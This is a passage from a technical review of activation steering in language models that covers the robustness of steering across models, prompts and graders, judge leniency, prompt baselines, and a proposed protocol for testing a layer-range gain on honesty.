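TruthfulQA, one of the eight benchmarks on which Dr.LLM lost accuracy on average, comes closer to measuring honesty because it tests whether a model chooses the true answer over a common misconception. Unlike MASK, it does not test whether a model sticks to what it believes under pressure. The circular text that pruned models produce is a change in behaviour, but it is damage that nobody would use as a control.

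Repeating a range might still change tone or honesty, and a weaker repeat would make this easy to test. If R(h) is the stream after one pass through a range, then

(1 − w) · R(h) + w · R(R(h))

moves smoothly from the ordinary model at w = 0 to a full repeat at w = 1. An experimenter could plot MASK honesty and coherence against w for layers 7 to 15 of Qwen3-4B, then do the same for other ranges of nine layers.

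## How well the results hold across models, prompts and graders

Most experiments on layers use a few models, prompts in one style and a single measure of success. When researchers vary these conditions, many steering results become much weaker. Few of these repeat experiments test gains or repeated ranges, so the evidence comes mainly from steering vectors and related methods.

### Rerunning methods on more models

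Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, reran three published methods on models that the original studies had not covered. One of them, DoLa, depends directly on a choice of layer range. It compares the next-token probabilities after the last layer, q_L, with those that the logit lens gives at an earlier layer, q_P, and scores each likely token by

log q_L(token) − log q_P(token)

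The method assumes that factual knowledge enters the prediction in later layers, so the true answer should gain the most probability from earlier to later layers. Within a chosen range, it picks the layer whose probabilities differ most from those of the final layer.

Da Silva and colleagues tried four layer ranges in each of ten models of about 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the best setting for each model, accuracy on the version of TruthfulQA with one right answer rose in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three. It rose from 26 to 32 per cent in the first Llama 7B and fell from 44 to 39 per cent in Qwen 2 72B. The original study tested only Llama models, and even there part of the published improvement came from a scoring error. Correcting the error reduced the improvement on a second version of the test from 23 points to 11.

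The logit lens suggests why the method rarely works. In the models that Da Silva and colleagues plotted, the probabilities of right and wrong answers both stay low and then jump at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with an early one reveals little about which answer is right. The researchers looked for a cause in the models' architecture and training but found no clear pattern.

The other two methods try to replace worked examples in a prompt with a vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with ten solved examples, and the experimenter adds it to the stream at one layer. A task vector is the stream itself at one layer, taken from a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the stream of a new prompt. Da Silva and colleagues tested these methods on up to 36 models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and 11 tasks, such as naming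 antonyms and capitals. They counted how many combinations of model and task came close to the accuracy that five ordinary examples give:

| Method | Over half of that accuracy | Over 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best setting | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

The score in the second row is biased upward because it is the best result from a search over eight numbers of heads, eight strengths and every layer, which is up to 2,048 settings in a 32-layer model. The researchers also scored each setting on only 50 word pairs. Sweeps over layer ranges have the same bias when only the best result is kept.

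The best layer varied widely between models and between tasks, and in some models no layer worked, so even a separate search in each model may find nothing. Post-trained models responded better to function vectors on average than their base versions did, but worse to task vectors.

### Rewording the prompt

Results can also change within a single model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that vectors transfer poorly to prompts unlike those they came from. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested much smaller changes to the spelling or wording of a question that kept its meaning roughly the same. They used five models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, four steering methods and yes-or-no questions about six personas.

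Researchers checked whether steering still raised the logit of the wanted answer relative to the other one when a question was reworded. In Qwen3-14B, a PCA vector for "self-improvement" did so on 74 per cent of the original questions and 10 per cent of the reworded ones. The paper's abstract calls this a drop of up to 64 per cent, but the drop is 64 percentage points.

Le and Le searched for the rewordings that made the wanted answer least likely, so ordinary typing errors would probably do less harm. The search stopped once that answer's probability fell below 0.3, which largely explains why the probabilities after rewording look uniformly low.

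Steering also had little effect in some models before any rewording. For "impact maximisation" in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the wanted answer had an average probability of 0.74 without steering and 0.73 to 0.75 with it. Rewording lowered this to about 0.28, but because steering had barely changed the probability to begin with, the fall mostly reflects a change in how the model answers without steering.

Le and Le conclude that steering weakened on nearly every question. That fits the results for Qwen3-14B, where steering weakened on more than 60 per cent of the questions in 23 of 24 conditions. In Qwen3-4B, however, it weakened on fewer than half the questions in 13 of 24 conditions.

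The choice of layer also depended on how the prompts were worded. Le and Le reworded the prompts they used to build the vectors and reran LayerNavigator. They report in their abstract that the top layer moved by up to 17 positions, but their tables include average shifts of 20 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 21 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has only 28 layers. Many shifts were much smaller.

The distance from the best layer in a full sweep is more informative than the size of the shift, because a large shift would not matter if steering worked equally well at both layers. For average-difference vectors in Qwen3-14B, LayerNavigator's choice was 0 to 4 layers from the best one with the original prompts and 6 to 17 layers away with the reworded ones. These distances do not show how much of the steering effect was lost, but they are a good reason to choose layers with prompts in several wordings.

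A small part of the steering vector may cause some of this fragility. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measured how sharply a model's behaviour curves as the vector changes in different directions. Removing the sharpest part of a vector reduced the curvature along it by a median factor of four. The remaining vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.974 with the original, so the removed part could be up to about 23 per cent of the original's length, which is not negligible. Steering along the sharp directions alone pushed behaviour the wrong way on 53 to 100 per cent of inputs.

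### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Steering may also lose its effect while the model is still writing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects and steered every token of the answer towards an unrelated topic. They took the directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split a model's activations into many features, some of which match a recognisable topic. A judge model scored how well the answers addressed the question, and the researchers set the steering strength so that first attempts averaged 30 out of 100, compared with about 90 without steering.

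Sometimes a model wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and began again while the steering was still on. McKenzie and colleagues counted this as a recovery if the last attempt scored higher than the first. Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.8 per cent of 4,877 answers. The rate was below 1 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and in the Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 answers.

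The difference may not be due to size, because only one model had more than 27 billion parameters, and the researchers also steered it at a different depth (41 per cent, compared with 48 to 62 per cent for the others).

The restarts seem to be mainly a reaction to the off-topic text. When McKenzie and colleagues began an answer with such text and left steering off, the model corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent when they steered it. But the text after the model's own corrections improved about twice as much as text after an on-topic opening of the same length, so the preceding words do not explain the whole recovery. This recovery differs from the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate while computing a single token.

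Explicit recovery is too rare in small models to explain why steering often fails, and users cannot rely on it to correct a badly chosen setting. The count includes only recoveries with an announced restart, so small models may still drift back to the question without one. A judge should therefore read the whole answer. The system prompt should also stay the same throughout a test, because telling the 70-billion-parameter model to return to the topic raised its share of answers with a restart from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent.

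### Logit margins and written answers

Many steering experiments measure only the scores of two possible answers, which can be a poor guide to what the model writes. A small, unreviewed 2026 experiment compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The experimenter averaged the difference between the two models' activations, scaled it to half the length of the residual stream vector, and added it to the original model at layer 15.

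On multiple-choice questions, the logit margin in favour of the safe answer fell from 25.1 to −0.2. A random direction of the same length left the margin at 19.9. By this measure, the bad-advice direction had completely removed the preference for safe answers, and the random control suggested that the effect was specific. A judge that did not know which condition each answer came from then rated 15 written answers per condition:

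| Change to the original model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Random direction | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Bad-advice direction | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Nine of the 15 answers were still safe, and the difference of three answers from the random direction could easily be due to chance. A margin compares two fixed options at one point in the text. When a model writes freely, it selects from all its tokens hundreds of times and can give safe advice in words that neither option contains.

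The margin can also rank methods in the wrong order. To repair the fine-tuned model, the experimenter tried a system prompt with an instruction to be cautious and a prompt with three examples of safe answers. The margin slightly favoured the instruction, at 12.7 compared with 11.7 for the examples. But when the model wrote 36 answers, 10 were safe with the instruction and 23 were safe with the examples.

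### How a lenient judge rewards broken text

Researchers usually use another language model to grade written answers. Suppose that steering towards kindness makes a model repeat "kind, caring, gentle" until it reaches its length limit. A grader that rates only kindness could give this answer full marks. Stronger steering would then seem to work better even as the answers became useless.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, reduce this risk by asking the judge for three scores from 0 to 2. C rates how well the answer includes the intended concept, I rates how well it relates to the instruction, and F rates its fluency. They combine the scores with the harmonic mean,

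3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which counts as 0 if any of the three is 0. The repetitive answer might get 2 for the concept and 0 for the other two, for an overall score of 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.67.

But a lenient judge might give 1 for relevance because kindness has something to do with the question, and 1 for fluency because the words are real. The harmonic mean is then 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1), or 1.2. That is higher than the average score of any method researchers have compared on Gemma 2 2B with this measure, so the formula helps only if the judge gives zeros.

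Researchers can check how reliably a judge model grades by giving it deliberately broken answers and by having a second model grade the same texts. McKenzie and colleagues compared their judge with four others and found no significant differences in the outcomes.

### A plain prompt as the baseline

An intervention that really changes a model's written answers may still not be justified if a user could get the same change by asking for it. Wu and colleagues compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each layer they tested, they used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They chose the steering strength on half of the instructions for each concept and scored the other half. Prompting beat every steering method they tested, and fine-tuning came second.

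Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, list the scores for interventions at layer 20:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Average-difference vector | 0.18 | 0.32 |

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), GPT-4o-mini wrote a separate prompt for each concept, and these prompts averaged 93 tokens. A casual one-line instruction such as "be kind" might do worse.

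A low steering score can also come from a poor choice of vector. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled autoencoder features with a supervised method and came close to the LoRA score, which is still below prompting. According to *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), the benchmark's concepts come from autoencoder features and are often very narrow, and its sampled instructions were not designed to test them. Mentioning a bridge in an answer is quite different from staying honest under pressure, so these results do not settle whether prompting is also better for honesty or tone.

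Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that prompts have an advantage because their effect on the activations varies greatly from token to token, while a constant steering vector adds the same amount to every token. They train a steering method to imitate prompts in cases where prompting succeeds, and argue that this method could in principle beat prompting on average.

Jin and colleagues report that their own method does beat prompting. A trained network reads the current stream h and a written description c of the concept, then changes the stream at layer 20 in three steps:

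h → h + (T/3) · v(h, t, c)

Here v is the network's output, t marks the progress through the steps, and T sets the total strength. On concepts absent from training, the method scored 1.015 in the 2B model (95 per cent interval 0.968 to 1.060), clearly ahead of prompting at 0.762. In the 9B model, it scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091. If the 9B score is about as uncertain as the 2B score, this lead of 0.022 could be due to chance.

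The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which also generates the example answers in AxBench's training data. Some of the lead could therefore come from imitating a style that the judge scores more highly. Using a judge from another developer would help rule this out.

The result shows that changing activations can beat a prompt, but it is weak evidence that a gain or a fixed vector could do the same, because the changes came from an added network. For the 2B model, that network has 97.6 million parameters and was trained on 16,000 concepts. When trained on only 1,900, it did worse than prompting. Its scores also did not rise or fall steadily with depth. It scored 1.044 at layer 10, 0.946 at layer 15 and 1.015 at layer 20.

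In an experiment on summaries, combining prompting with steering gave the best balance of quality and control. Prompting alone preserved quality but gave weaker control than steering. Someone testing a layer range should therefore try it both with and without a prompt.

### A test for a layer-range gain

Suppose a gain of 1.3 on blocks 10 to 18 of Qwen2.5-3B seems to make answers more honest. The experimenter should first fix the range, the gain and the judge's instructions using one set of prompts. Eight checks can then catch different ways in which the result might mislead:

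| Check | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|
| The same gain on randomly chosen ranges of nine blocks | Almost any range has the same effect |
| Random directions as large as the change the gain makes | Any disturbance of that size has the same effect |
| Several gains, such as 0.7, 0.85, 1.15, 1.3 and 1.5 | The gain does nothing up to a point and then breaks the text |
| Full written answers | Only the scores of fixed options change |
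| Unrelated tasks, such as maths and summaries | The gain changes or damages other behaviour |
| A second judge from another developer | The first judge rewards broken text or a favoured style |
| A carefully written prompt without the gain | A user could get the effect without changing the model |
| New prompts, some of them reworded | The setting suits only the prompts used to choose it |

Of the 27 other ranges of nine blocks, 11 share no block with blocks 10 to 18. These 11 are the best comparison, because a range such as 11 to 19 would scale nearly the same writes as 10 to 18.

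The random directions need some care. At each block, a gain of 1.3 adds 0.3 · f(h) to the stream, so the simplest control adds

0.3 · ‖f(h)‖ · r

where r is a random direction of length 1. With about two thousand numbers in the stream, r will be almost perpendicular to it, while the block's write may point partly along it. The random vector would then turn the stream further and could do more damage than the gain. A fairer control keeps the part of the write that lies along the stream and randomises only the rest. Repeating it with several random directions guards against an unusual draw.

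Testing a layer range at several strengths helps to show whether a poor result comes from the range itself or from steering too strongly. The even band that lowered honesty in Llama 3.1 8B was tested at one total strength, so either could have been the cause. For the later checks, the strength should stay fixed, as it does in the stress tests of *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026). Retuning it for every new set of prompts would hide failures that a user with one setting would encounter.

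The test also needs enough prompts. If the gain changes the judge's verdict on 20 per cent of 400 answers, the standard error of the change in honesty is about 2.2 percentage points. With 15 answers and the same rate of changed verdicts, it would be about 11.5 points, and the test would miss most useful effects.

The prompt baseline is the check that needs the fewest resources, and *On representation steering* (2025) recommends always starting with it. Comparisons with random layer ranges and random directions can come next, at the chosen gain. If a random range or direction raises honesty by the same amount, a second judge or a large set of new prompts is unnecessary.
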